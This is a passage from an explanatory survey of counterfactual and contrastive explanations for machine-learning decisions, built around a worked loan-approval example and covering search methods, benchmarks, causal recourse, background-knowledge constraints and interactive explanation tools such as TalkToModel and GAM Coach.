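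Wachter and colleagues showed that the choice of distance measure matters, using a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. For each of five students, they searched for the smallest change to these inputs that would lead to an average prediction. The first results included fractional and negative values for race, although the data contain only two codes for it. When the researchers restricted race to those two codes, the search returned impossible grade averages such as −1.6 and 8.4. They had measured distance with plain squared differences, so changes to the grade average added little to the distance because its range is much smaller than that of the exam score. Dividing by each feature's spread removed the impossible values. Adding up absolute changes instead of squared ones left the grade average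 unchanged for all five students.

In the final version, the explanations for both Black students included being white, while those for the three white students mentioned only the exam score. A white student who saw only his own explanation could therefore wrongly conclude that the model ignored race.

### A loan example worked by hand

Consider a lender that uses a very simple formula. With money in thousands of euros, it calculates

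0.05 × income − 0.10 × debts + 0.04 × age

and approves anyone who scores at least 2.7. A man aged 35 earns 40,000 euros a year and has debts of 10,000 euros. He scores 2.0 − 1.0 + 1.4 = 2.4, so the lender refuses him. Suppose the spreads are 10 for income, 4 for debts and 15 for age. He can gain the missing 0.3 points by changing any one of the three features:

| Feature | Change needed | Distance |
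|---|---|---|
| Age | from 35 to 42.5 | 7.5 ÷ 15 = 0.5 |
| Income | from 40,000 to 46,000 euros | 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6 |
| Debts | from 10,000 to 7,000 euros | 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 |

Combining changes does not shorten the distance. If half the points came from age and half from income, the distance would be 0.25 + 0.3 = 0.55, more than for changing age alone. The nearest contrastive example is therefore a man aged 42 and a half with the same income and debts.

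The search approaches this answer as λ increases:

| λ | Age in the best altered record | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.0 | 2.400 |
| 10 | 40.4 | 2.617 |
| 100 | 42.3 | 2.692 |
| 1,000 | 42.5 | 2.699 |

When λ is 1, the penalty for missing the target is so small that the best altered record is the original one. As λ grows, the score approaches 2.7 but never reaches it. The program therefore needs a target slightly above the threshold, or it will return a record that the lender would still refuse.

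"Be seven and a half years older" meets the method's standard because the altered record is approved and no other approved record is closer to the original. It is odd advice because the man cannot choose his age, but the expression doesn't include that limit, so a developer would have to add it as a constraint. The answer still shows him that the lender takes age into account, which the answers about income and debts would not.

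The result also depends on how the program measures distance. If it didn't divide by the spreads, debts would come first with a distance of 3, ahead of income with 6 and age with 7.5. If the lender then recorded money in euros instead of thousands of euros, the distances for debts and income would be 3,000 and 6,000, and age would come first again. If the program still divided by the spreads but added up squared changes, the nearest record would change all three features a little, to an income of about 41,950 euros, debts of 9,380 euros and an age of 38.5.

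### Asking for several different answers

The man would probably rather see all three single changes than only the nearest. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, designed DiCE to produce a set of altered records that differ from one another. It looks for the set that minimises

average miss + λ₁ × average distance from the original − λ₂ × diversity

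The miss is the gap between the model's output and the desired one. The developer chooses λ₁ and λ₂, which determine how much distance and diversity count. The formula subtracts diversity, so it favors sets whose members are far apart.

DiCE calculates diversity from the similarity of each pair of records, which is 1 ÷ (1 + the distance between them). For a set of two records, the diversity is 1 minus the square of their similarity. In the loan example, the records with ages of 42.5 and 43 are 0.03 apart, so their diversity is about 0.06. The record with an age of 42.5 and the one with an income of 46,000 euros are 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 apart, so their diversity is 0.77. For larger sets, DiCE puts all the similarities in a square table and takes its determinant, which is zero if any two records are identical.

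### Exact search

A step-by-step search cannot guarantee that it has found the nearest record, but an integer programming solver can. The solver is software that finds the best solution to a set of equations and inequalities in which some quantities must be whole numbers. The developer writes the model in this form and has the solver find the approved record with the smallest distance. Two methods from 2019, one by Chris Russell and one by Berk Ustun and colleagues, take this approach.

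Suppose the lender in the example records age in whole years. Rounding 42.5 up to 43 gives an approved record at a distance of 8 ÷ 15 = 0.53. A solver would find a closer one, with an age of 42 and an income of 40,400 euros, at a distance of 0.47 + 0.04 = 0.51.

MACE, which Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues published in 2020, uses a logic solver to check whether there is an approved record within a given distance. If the solver finds one within 0.8, none within 0.4, and one within 0.6, the smallest possible distance is between 0.4 and 0.6. By repeatedly halving the remaining range, MACE can get as close to that smallest distance as the developer wants.

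Solvers can also prove that no acceptable change exists, whereas a step-by-step search that finds none may have missed one. But solvers are slower. Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026) note in *RecourseBench* that solving time often grows exponentially for large datasets or deep neural networks.

### Rules instead of single records

Unlike an altered record, which shows one way to get an approval, a contrastive rule describes many. *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees* (van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues, 2018) extracts such rules from a surrogate decision tree. The method trains the tree to separate the foil from all other outcomes, giving the most weight to records similar to the applicant's. It then finds the leaf that contains the applicant (the fact-leaf) and the nearest leaf that predicts the foil (the foil-leaf). The rule consists of the conditions on the path to the foil-leaf,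 except those also on the path to the fact-leaf, which cannot explain the difference.

For the man with a score of 2.4, the tree might first check whether his income is above 44,000 euros and, if it isn't, then check whether his debts are below 6,000 euros, predicting an approval if they are. The two leaves below this second test share the condition on income and differ only in the condition on debts, which gives the rule "the lender would have approved the loan if your debts had been below 6,000 euros". This is true for him, although debts of 7,000 euros would have been low enough. But the tree is only an approximation, and it would also predict an approval for a 25-year-old with the same income and debts of 5,500 euros, who would score only 2.45.

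Van der Waa and colleagues tested the method with four types of model on each of three small datasets. The rules had 1.33 conditions on average, and the trees' fidelity, measured by F1 score, was 0.93. The F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms, so this figure is not the share of matching outputs. For three of the four models on the diabetes data, the method sometimes found no difference between fact and foil, and so gave no explanation.

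One of their examples also seems reversed. A user asks why a flower is a Setosa iris and not a Versicolor, and the system replies that a Versicolor would have petals at most 0.8 centimetres wide. In the iris dataset, Setosa, not Versicolor, has petals that narrow. A fidelity score would not catch this kind of mistake, because it measures the tree and not the sentence the system produces from it.

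LORE, by Riccardo Guidotti and colleagues, also trains a decision tree on records close to the applicant's. To get enough examples of both outcomes, it generates these records with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines records. LORE then returns the rule that led to the refusal and one or more contrastive rules, choosing those with the fewest conditions the applicant fails to meet.

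### What makes one explanation better than another?

Researchers mainly use five measures to compare methods:

| Measure | Meaning | Better if |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | share of altered records that get the desired output | higher |
| Proximity | distance between the original and the altered record | lower |
| Sparsity | number of features changed | lower |
| Plausibility | how closely the altered record resembles real ones | higher |
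| Diversity | how much the altered records for one person differ from one another | higher |

The definitions vary between studies. Some measure plausibility by the altered record's distance to the nearest real records, and others train a separate model to estimate how common such a record would be. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) defines the diversity of a single altered record as how independent its changed features are of one another.

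Improving one measure often makes another worse. The nearest approved record usually lies at the threshold, but most people who were approved may be well beyond it, so a method that looks for a typical approved applicant must make larger changes. *PAR* (2026) found this trade-off between plausibility and proximity across the methods it compared. Diversity can also reduce plausibility. If two features nearly always rise and fall together, such as income and income tax, there are few realistic ways to change them. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) reports that strong relationships like this often force a choice between diversity and plausibility.

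The same paper found that methods that changed fewer features also tended to stay closer to the original record. That is not always so, as Ahmed and colleagues found when they compared 27 methods. In one test, they used a linear model of credit risk with 20 features and selected up to 50 people with unfavourable predictions. Three of the methods found a valid change for every person, but each did best on a different measure:

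| Method | Features changed | Distance from the original | Distance from real records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' search | 7.7 | 0.128 | 0.170 |
| CoGS | 1.0 | 0.331 | 0.335 |
| CFVAE | 12.8 | 2.137 | 0.026 |

Wachter and colleagues' search stayed closest to the original records but changed almost eight features. CoGS changed only one feature but moved more than twice as far from the original records. CFVAE, which uses a neural network trained to generate realistic records, came closest to real people's data by altering most of the record. Part of the gap in distance between the first two methods comes from Ahmed and colleagues' use of Euclidean distance, which squares each change and so favours many small changes over one large one, as in the loan example.

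In a separate test on German credit data with a neural network, the altered records that DiCE produced for each person were more diverse than those from a method called Diverse Dist, but also much further from the original record. DiCE's records were 1.07 apart on average, compared with 0.26 for Diverse Dist, and their distance from the original was 1.10, compared with 0.23.

Results on a simple model may not carry over to a complex one. When Ahmed and colleagues replaced the linear credit model with a neural network, the validity of Wachter and colleagues' search fell from 100% to 70%, and its running time for the whole group rose from 0.8 to 38 seconds. DiCE's validity stayed at 100%, but it took almost six minutes, which could matter if a bank wants to show applicants an explanation as soon as it refuses them.

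*CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 methods on 18 datasets and also found that none was best overall. Among the methods that explain individual decisions, CADEX made the smallest changes and DiCE changed the fewest features. PPCEF and CCHVAE combined almost perfect validity with high plausibility. The slowest method, CEGP, took an average of 474 seconds, compared with about 12 for CCHVAE.

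Furman and colleagues also tested methods that look for changes to recommend to a whole population or to groups within it. AReS, which looks for one fixed change that suits everyone, succeeded for only 17% of people in the Adult Income data. GLOBE-CE and GLANCE did much better. GLOBE-CE lets the size of the change vary from person to person, and GLANCE can also divide people into groups. T-CREx, another method for groups, seldom succeeded, but when it did, its changes were smaller and more plausible than GLANCE's.

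The two benchmarks produced very different results for CCHVAE. Furman and colleagues estimated how common each altered record would be and found CCHVAE to be one of the most plausible methods. Ahmed and colleagues measured the distance to real records, and in their test with the linear credit model, CCHVAE came 20th of the 22 methods with results. The benchmarks also used different datasets and settings, so their different definitions of plausibility may not explain the whole gap. A bank that wanted realistic explanations could still choose or reject CCHVAE depending on which benchmark it consulted.

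## What goes wrong when an explanation ignores what is known about the world?

The search in the loan example returned the same man seven and a half years older, because the developer had not added the fact that he cannot choose his age. State and colleagues call such information background knowledge, which they define as anything relevant to the decision that does not appear explicitly in the data, such as a law of nature or a customer's need for a minimum amount of credit. They cite a survey by Beckh and colleagues, *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* (2021), for the view that such knowledge can greatly improve explanations.

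### Five kinds of background knowledge

| Kind of knowledge | Example | Advice that may result without it |
|---|---|---|
| Features that cannot change | Nobody can change their birthplace | "Be born in another town" |
| Features that change in one direction | People only get older | "Be five years younger" |
| Features that follow from others | A higher income helps people pay off debts | "Earn 6,000 euros more", when 3,000 would be enough |
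| Combinations that do not occur | No 25-year-old has spent 15 years in one job | "Have 15 years in your job", to a 25-year-old |
| The person's own needs | The applicant needs 10,000 euros | "Ask for 5,000 euros" |

State's *Logic Programming for XAI* gives an example with two of these faults. A bank refuses a loan of 10,000 to a 45-year-old without a job. According to the contrastive rule, the bank would lend to jobless people aged 40 or under who ask for at most 5,000. The applicant cannot become younger, and a loan of half the size may be useless.

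Some of this knowledge is a matter of judgement. For example, people can marry or divorce, but few would want a bank to recommend either.

Background knowledge changes the answer for the man in the loan example. He is 35, earns 40,000 euros, has debts of 10,000 euros and needs another 0.3 points.

| What the search takes into account | Nearest way to an approval |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Age 42.5 |
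| His age is fixed | Income of 46,000 euros |
| His age is fixed, and each extra 1,000 euros of income lets him repay 500 euros of debt | Income of 43,000 euros, which brings his debts down to 8,500 euros |
| His age and income are both fixed | Debts of 7,000 euros |

Treating his age as fixed is a simplification, since he will get older while he works on the rest. If he applies again in two years, his age will have added 0.08 points, and an income of 44,400 euros would be enough.

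### Ruling out changes that people cannot make

The most direct way to add such knowledge is to limit what the search may change. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, look for an action **a**, a list of changes to a person's record **x**, that solves this problem:

minimise cost(a), subject to f(x + a) = approval and a ∈ A(x)

A(x) is the set of actions open to a person with record x, and the developer defines it feature by feature. Birthplace cannot change. "Has a doctorate" may go from no to yes but not back, and the number of credit cards may only change by whole numbers. The developer can also add rules about groups of features, for instance that an action may change only one feature in a group.

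The developer therefore has to know which features can change, in which direction and how far. How far they can change is the hardest to determine. Without an upper limit on income, a linear model that uses income would approve anyone who earned enough, even if that meant going from 50,000 dollars a year to a million.

Ustun and colleagues used an integer programming solver, which took less than a tenth of a second to find the easiest permitted action or prove that none existed. A proof that someone cannot change the result can be as valuable as advice, because it reveals a problem with the model. On data about 30,000 credit card customers, the researchers allowed changes only to spending, payments and education. They trained logistic regressions with increasingly heavy penalties that push the model to use fewer features. Heavier penalties hardly affected accuracy, but they left fewer people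 able to obtain a favourable prediction. Among those who could, the median person had to move at least one feature by 39 percentiles under heavy penalties, compared with 20 under light ones.

Ustun and colleagues found that some people could do nothing to change the model's decision because it used a feature that recorded whether they had *ever* defaulted. Someone who had defaulted once could never change that feature. A developer could replace it with one that records only recent defaults.

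In another test, they trained one model on a full set of borrowers and one on the same set without the borrowers under 35. To be approved, the median young adult needed to move at least one feature by 14 percentiles under the full model and by 66 under the other. A lender with few young customers in its data could therefore unintentionally make approval much harder for young applicants to reach.

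Constraints rule out only the changes that someone thought to exclude. One list of changes that Ustun and colleagues generated for a 28-year-old included raising the number of payments made 60 to 89 days late from zero to one. The solver allowed this because it is possible, but no lender would want to send such advice. Another applicant had asked for 7,432 dollars over 36 months. Because nobody had set a minimum loan amount, one option on her list was to borrow 912 dollars over seven months and get a telephone.

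Many later methods accept constraints too. State and colleagues compare their own tool with 16 others and find that ten of the others let the user enforce constraints, including DiCE and the solver-based MACE. Wachter and colleagues' search and LORE do not. It is therefore too sweeping to say that explanation methods cannot use background knowledge. But even a method that accepts constraints accounts for ageing only if a developer writes a constraint for it.

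### Changes that cause other changes

A list of permitted changes still treats each feature as if a person could change it separately, though Wachter and colleagues did suggest varying income and career together to keep the altered record realistic.

*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) shows why causal links between features matter to someone who wants to act on an explanation. In its example, a lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance reaches 225,000 dollars. An applicant with a salary of 75,000 dollars and a balance of 25,000 dollars reaches only 200,000 and is refused. The nearest approved records have either a salary of 100,000 dollars or a balance of 30,000 dollars, with the other figure unchanged. But if people save 30% of their salary, a raise of 10,000 dollars also adds 3,000 dollars to the balance, which is enough for approval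 (85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000).

To work this out, Karimi and colleagues use a structural causal model. This is a set of equations stating how each feature depends on others, plus a term for everything else that affects the feature. An action is then an intervention, which sets one feature to a new value and lets the consequences follow. Suppose that for the man in the loan example, with money in thousands of euros,

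debts = 26 − 0.5 × income + u

where u stands for his other circumstances. The calculation has three steps:

1. Find u. For an income of 40, the equation without u gives debts of 6. He has debts of 10, so u is 4.
2. Set his income to the new value, 43.
3. Recalculate his debts with the same u. They are 26 − 21.5 + 4 = 8.5.

His new score is 2.15 − 0.85 + 1.4 = 2.7, so the lender approves him. An ordinary search would not choose this answer even if the record were among its candidates. The record's distance would be 0.3 for income plus 0.375 for debts, a total of 0.675, while an income of 46,000 euros with unchanged debts would have a distance of 0.6. The search would rank the smaller raise as the larger change because it counts the fall in debts as extra effort, even though the raise causes it.

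Otherwise good advice can also fail because of its side effects. Karimi and colleagues give the example of rice farmers who move their field uphill to improve the yield. Every 100 metres of height lowers the temperature by about one degree, which could cancel the benefit. Similarly, if the man borrowed an extra 500 euros for every extra 1,000 euros he earned, he would gain 0.05 points for income and lose 0.05 for debts, so no raise would get him the loan.

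Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, changing just the features named in a contrastive example is guaranteed to work only if those features do not affect any others. Otherwise, the person would also have to prevent the side effects, for instance by keeping their debts the same while earning more. That could take extra effort, which the distance measure ignores.

*Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers*, a 2019 paper by Mahajan and colleagues, builds causal relations into a generative model, a neural network that produces altered records. One approach is to use the causal equations when measuring distance, so that a record counts as far from the original if its features do not fit those equations. *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* argues that this may preserve too much. If income normally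 depends on education, for example, a method that preserves this relationship will tend not to raise someone's income without also raising their education, even when the question is what a higher income would do. The paper proposes cutting the link between the changed feature and its causes while keeping the other links.

### When the causal model is wrong

These methods require someone to know much more than which features can change. Karimi and colleagues can calculate an exact answer only if every equation is correct and no hidden factor influences several features at once. Mahajan and colleagues left it to future work to learn causal constraints from data and expert knowledge.

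A small mistake about how the man will behave can make the advice fail. Suppose a bank tells him that an income of 43,000 euros will be enough, because it assumes that he will repay 500 euros of debt for every extra 1,000 he earns. If he repays only 200, his debts will fall only to 9,400 euros and his score will be 2.61. The bank will refuse him again, although he did what it asked. He would have needed an income of about 44,300 euros. The cruder advice to earn 46,000 euros would have worked in either case, because it did not depend on him repaying any debt.

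*Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) proves that more data cannot always fix this. If an action affects other features, a developer generally cannot guarantee the result for one person without the true equations, however much data they have. Even a randomised experiment may not be enough. In a trial of debt counselling, for example, half of the participants might clear their debts in both the counselled group and the control group. Counselling may make no difference to anyone, or it may help everyone who would otherwise have failed and distract everyone who would have succeeded. The totals are the same in both cases, but the right advice for a particular person is different.

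The researchers propose two ways to handle this uncertainty. One considers many possible equations that fit the data and recommends an action only if the model's expected output exceeds the threshold by a margin. This margin grows with the uncertainty, so the advice is more demanding when the evidence is weak. The other estimates the average effect of an action on people similar to the applicant, which requires no assumption about the form of the equations. In tests on artificial and partly artificial loan data, both gave more reliable recommendations than methods that use a single best guess. Both still require the developer to know which features affect which others. A bank using either method would also need to tell applicants that the recommended action gives them a probability of getting the loan, not a guarantee.

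### Staying close to real records

Another strategy is to look for altered records that resemble those of real people. FACE (feasible and actionable counterfactual explanations) connects similar past records. It then uses a shortest-path algorithm to find a chain of small steps from the applicant to someone with the desired outcome, through regions where the data contain many people. The chain avoids combinations of characteristics that do not occur, without anyone having to list them.

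FACE needs plenty of representative data, and the developer must decide how close two records must be to count as connected. It does not need causal equations, but each step on the path leads to a different person. The data may contain many people who earn slightly more than the applicant and owe slightly less, without showing that anyone moved from the first position to the second. If the data contain few people like the applicant, there may be no path. Unless the developer adds a constraint on age, a path can also lead to younger people.

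In medicine, experts have already organised much of the relevant knowledge. Doctor XAI explains predictions about patients using an ontology, a structured catalogue of concepts and how they relate. According to *Reason to explain* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2023), it uses the ICD-9-CM classification of diagnoses to generate meaningful variations of a patient's record. Such a catalogue can show that two kinds of pneumonia are closer to each other than either is to a broken wrist, which the code numbers alone may not show. The method needs a good catalogue, and a classification of diseases does not indicate which conditions a patient could avoid.

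### Do people learn more from plausible examples?

In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) found that the closest examples were more useful to people than realistic ones. They had expected the opposite, as many researchers assume.

Participants in the study played an online game in which they looked after aliens. In each of 12 rounds, they chose how many leaves from each of five plants to feed them. Good combinations increased the number of aliens, and bad ones reduced it. Participants weren't told the rule, which was that more of plant 2 helped, but only if the meal also contained one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four of plant 5. After every second round, they saw what they could have chosen for a better result. One group saw the better meal closest to their own, and the other saw a "plausible" one, which had to appear in the data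 used to train the model.

The researchers recruited 100 people and analysed the results of 74, after excluding those who failed checks on attention and data quality. In the last two rounds, participants who saw the closest meals had significantly more aliens, with effect sizes of 0.69 and 1.10 standard deviations, but the difference over the whole game was not statistically significant.

Participants did not notice any benefit, as both groups rated the explanations about equally helpful and easy to use. The more successful group, which saw the closest meals, was also no better at saying which plants mattered to the rule. Its members classified 2.85 of the five plants correctly, compared with 3.21 in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

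Kuhl and colleagues suggest that the closest examples were easier to learn from because they differed less from what the participants had just done. Beginners had no idea what aliens normally eat, so a common meal was no more believable to them than a rare one. A loan applicant, however, has a good idea of which incomes and debts go together.

The design also limits what the result can show about plausibility. The full data contained every possible meal equally often, and the researchers trained the model on a small sample so that the closest examples would differ from the plausible ones. A meal was therefore "implausible" only because it was missing from the sample, not because of anything about the aliens. In lending, by contrast, a combination of traits may be missing from the data because no such person exists.

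The experiment did not test the other kinds of background knowledge, because players could change every plant and changing one did not affect the others. Kuhl and colleagues contrast this with a bank customer, who cannot get younger and whose income affects her savings. Their result is a reason to test typical examples on users before requiring them, especially when people want to learn how a model works, but it does not justify recommending impossible changes.

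### What the record leaves out

Even a correct causal model of the features would leave out much of what an applicant needs to know. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) examines contrastive explanations and the short lists of reasons that American lenders send to people they refuse. Both mention only a few features, and both rely on assumptions that are easy to overlook.

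One mistake is to assume that a change in a feature corresponds to a clear action. "Increase your income" could mean asking for a raise, working longer hours or finding a new job. If the lender also counts time in the current job, a new job resets that feature to zero, so the applicant may be refused despite reaching the income given in the explanation. If the explanation didn't mention time in the job, she had no reason to consider it. How long a change takes also matters, since someone who could qualify either by earning 5,000 dollars more or by staying in the same job for six more months has no need to spend six exhausting months working for the raise.

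Contrastive explanations can also go wrong by relying on the training data to show which changes are comparable. Dividing each feature by its typical spread might make one year in a job equal to 5,000 dollars of income at one lender and 10,000 at another, only because the lenders have different customers. Neither figure reflects the money, effort or time the person would need to make the change, which Barocas and colleagues consider the sensible measure.

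People also have goals besides getting the loan. An explanation might favour staying in the current job when the applicant wants to leave for one with better health insurance. A higher income would improve many parts of her life, so raising it may be her best option even if a smaller change would get her the loan.

The remaining assumptions concern the model. One is that it will stay the same until the applicant applies again, and another is that moving in the recommended direction always helps. A model might favour people with two to four years in their job but not those with five or more, so someone who overshoots could be worse off. Researchers also tend to treat the outcome as a simple yes or no, although lenders also set interest rates. An applicant may follow the advice and qualify only for a loan that is too expensive for her, without learning that a different change would have led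 to a cheaper one.

A developer could address some of this with more constraints, for example by requiring every step towards the target to improve the score. Most of the rest depends on facts about the applicant that the lender does not have.

### Usable advice can hide evidence of bias

Holding the man's age constant produces advice he can follow, but it also removes the only answer that showed him the lender considers age. He would need that answer if he suspected the lender of discriminating against younger applicants.

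Barocas and colleagues see this as a general danger of explanations that focus on what is easiest to change. Such explanations can hide the fact that a decision depended largely on race or another unchangeable characteristic, and may even convince people that the result was within their control. A list of the main reasons for a refusal has a different purpose, for which the features that are hardest to change may be the most important to mention.

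In a 2023 paper, State and colleagues use an invented dialogue to show the benefit of letting age vary in an explanation. A 35-year-old applicant who needs at least 10,000 euros is given two options: pay off a car lease or be ten years older. The second seems odd, so the applicant asks about otherwise identical people aged 35 or less and learns that the model always rejects them. If the developer had fixed age, the odd option would never have appeared.

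Even when the search can vary age, age may not appear in the explanation. Suppose the lender in the loan example gave 0.03 points for each year of age instead of 0.04, and the man still fell 0.3 points short. He would need to be ten years older, which is a distance of 0.67. The change in income would be closer, at 0.6, so he would see nothing about age although the lender still counted it. A search for evidence of bias should therefore hold the other features constant and vary only age. Even that would miss indirect effects, because a model that counts years of credit history can disadvantage young people without using age.

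The constraints on an explanation should therefore depend on its purpose. State recommends a full set for advice but few or none for finding errors or bias, perhaps just limits that keep values within a sensible range. The same man may need both kinds of explanation. If he receives only the advice, he may never think to ask for a search for errors or bias.

### Who should choose the constraints?

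The lender is the obvious candidate, because it has the model and produces the explanation, but it also has its own interests. Barocas and colleagues point out that a lender has to decide which interest rate an explanation should aim for, and could choose the most profitable one. Similarly, a lender could declare an embarrassing feature unchangeable and claim that this helps applicants by giving them only practical advice.

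Even a lender that sincerely wants to help would need to know about the applicant's health, family and plans to recommend the right change. To respect her choices, it would have to invade her privacy. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox. They compare it with hiring a lawyer. Clients reveal private matters and let the lawyer make decisions for them, but the lawyer has a legal duty to act in their interest and a lender does not. Barocas and colleagues suggest exploring a similar duty for institutions that explain their decisions, and they want these institutions at least to disclose how they generate explanations.

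The applicant knows her own needs best, but she may not be able to list all her constraints before she sees any options. She also cannot tell from outside the model which features affect each other in it. Recent research has begun to consider constraints specific to individuals as well as those that apply to everyone, as the title of *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) indicates. UGCE, a method from 2025, updates an explanation when the user revises the constraints.

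Different people could supply different kinds of knowledge. Developers can record once that a person's age cannot decrease, along with other such rules, and a regulator can check the list. Causal claims, such as how much debt people repay after a raise, need evidence, and a lender's records of earlier customers could provide some of it. Barocas and colleagues recommend studying what people in similar circumstances actually did before they obtained credit. The law could require lenders to run a search in which legally protected characteristics can vary, whatever constraints the lenders use when generating advice. Only the applicant can say what she needs, such as at least 10,000 euros.

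Writing all this down would be a lot of work for models with hundreds of features, and American examiners found a thousand or more in some auto lending models. A large language model could draft the constraints by suggesting which features people can change and which ones affect others. State and colleagues mention language models for a different task, turning finished explanations into readable text. Somebody would still need to check the draft, because a mistaken causal link leads to the same failed application whether a person or a program suggested it. The draft also couldn't include what an applicant needs the money for unless somebody asked her.

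## Why is one fixed answer not enough?

A person explaining something can ask what the listener wants to know. Tim Miller's survey of research on explanation describes explaining as a kind of conversation, in which people follow the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for conversation in general: speakers should say only what they have evidence for, say as much as the listener needs and no more, stay relevant and be clear. To follow these rules, the speaker has to know which contrast the listener has in mind and what the listener already knows.

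A loan officer can ask an applicant what she wants explained, but whoever writes a refusal letter has to guess. "You would have got the loan with 4,000 euros less debt" is little use to an applicant who paid off that debt last month and wonders why her file doesn't show it.

Answers also raise new questions. Miller imagines a person asking why a program labelled an animal a spider rather than a beetle. The program replies that it has eight legs, and the person objects that an octopus has eight legs too. The program should then reply that it only classifies arthropods, the group that includes insects and spiders. Mentioning this at the start would have been odd, because the octopus only came up in response to the first answer.

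The computer scientists Kacper Sokol and Peter Flach also want the listener to be able to adjust the explanation. In a passage that State and colleagues quote, Sokol and Flach write that truly interactive explanations let people "tweak, tune and personalise them".

A lender might be able to anticipate the questions and print all the answers for a formula with three features, since a letter could list the change needed in each. But a model with 20 features allows more than a million (2²⁰) choices of which features to hold fixed, and only the applicant knows which choice fits her life.

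### What practitioners ask for

For *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022), Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues interviewed 26 people who regularly used explanation methods at work. Fourteen were doctors who also did research on models for diagnosis, and 12 were policy researchers who studied models for financial decisions such as loan approvals. All had used feature scores such as LIME and SHAP. Eleven said they understood how LIME worked, and none understood the details of any other method.

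They valued these tools for giving them some understanding of complex models, but 25 disliked being unable to have a conversation with the tools and 24 disliked being unable to follow up on an explanation. Twenty-four raised the idea of a dialogue before the interviewers did. Many imagined asking the model about a decision as they would ask a colleague.

Almost as many, 24, disliked not knowing how accurate an explanation was, a problem that conversation alone would not fix. The same number wanted a dialogue system to tell them the accuracy. Only 17 thought the system should choose the explanation method for them.

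These experts examined models for a living, so people refused a loan may want something different. The experts also described what they thought would help them, which may differ from what actually helps.

### From choosing a foil to asking in ordinary language

Some kinds of interaction are much easier to provide than others. Take again the lender that approves anyone who scores at least 2.7 on 0.05 × income − 0.10 × debts + 0.04 × age, with income and debts in thousands of euros. The man it refused is 35, earns 40,000 euros and owes 10,000.

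| What he can do | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the foil | "Why did you approve my colleague, who has the same age and income?" | The colleague owes only 6,000 euros |
| Test his own change | "What if I paid off 2,000 euros?" | Still refused, with a score of 2.6 |
| Add conditions | "My age is fixed, and I can't earn more than 42,000 euros" | Earn 42,000 euros and reduce debts to 8,000 |
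| Withdraw a condition | "What if my age could vary after all?" | Approved at 42 and a half |
| Follow up in ordinary language | "Do those debts include my student loan?" | Depends on how the lender defines debts |

Testing a change requires only one run of the model, but adding or withdrawing a condition requires a new search. To answer the last question, a program has to work out what "those debts" refers to. The answer isn't in the formula, so somebody at the lender must have supplied it.

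State and colleagues compared 17 explanation methods and classed only three as interactive, including their own tool, REASONX. But several of the others accept constraints, so anyone who can run them can add a condition and run them again. An applicant who receives only a letter can't do this with any method.

### Glass-Box and TalkToModel

Sokol and Flach's Glass-Box is an early system that lets people speak or type questions in ordinary language and answers with explanations drawn from a decision tree. According to State and colleagues, Sokol and Flach tested it in different settings, which helped them work out what people want from an explanation. Such tests can improve a design, but finding out whether conversation helps people understand more requires a comparison with another tool.

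Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, made that comparison. Their system, TalkToModel, answers a question such as "What if they were twenty years older?" in three steps:

1. A language model translates the question into a command, using the earlier conversation to work out who "they" are.
2. The program carries out the command, here by raising the ages in the data and running the model again.
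3. It inserts the results into a sentence that the developers wrote in advance.

The language model doesn't write the answer, so it cannot make up a figure, but it can misinterpret the question. On 200 test questions about credit data, the best version produced exactly the right command for 63.5%. For questions that needed a type of command missing from its training examples, the share was 44.6%. A user may not notice such a mistake, because the system will correctly answer a different question.

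The researchers recruited 45 health workers, nearly all with no machine learning experience, and 13 machine learning professionals. Each participant answered ten multiple-choice questions about a model that predicts diabetes, five with TalkToModel and five with a popular dashboard of charts and menus. One question was whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient's prediction.

| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
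|---|---|---|
| Health workers: questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Health workers: correct, of those answered | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Professionals: questions answered | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Professionals: correct, of those answered | 62.5% | 100% |

If unanswered questions count as failures, the health workers got about 79% of questions right with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard. The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel, compared with 159 seconds with the dashboard.

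This is a large improvement in finding information. Almost half of the health workers' mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions that required them to open the right tab, select the right patient and rank the features. The study did not test whether participants could tell when the diabetes model was wrong, which someone contesting a decision has to do.

### GAM Coach and UGCE

*GAM Coach* (Wang, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool without chat, designed for loan applicants rather than analysts. The applicant sees several plans that would lead to approval. She can then specify how hard each feature would be to change, what range of values she would accept and how many features a plan may change. She can also try out values of her own and save the plans she likes. In one example plan, the applicant would borrow 9,000 dollars less and switch from renting to having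 a mortgage. She could rule out the mortgage and ask for another plan.

The tool works with explainable boosting machines, which are additive models that give each feature its own curve. Each curve is made of flat steps, so moving a feature to a new step changes the score by a known amount. A solver chooses at most one new step per feature and searches for the combination that reaches the threshold with the smallest total distance. Ratings of how hard each change is can alter the answer. Suppose the man in the loan example ruled out changing his age, and the program doubled the distance for income because he found it hard to earn more. The raise of 6,000 euros would then count as 1.2 instead of 0.6, and paying off 3,000 euros of debt, at 0.75, would become the nearest option.

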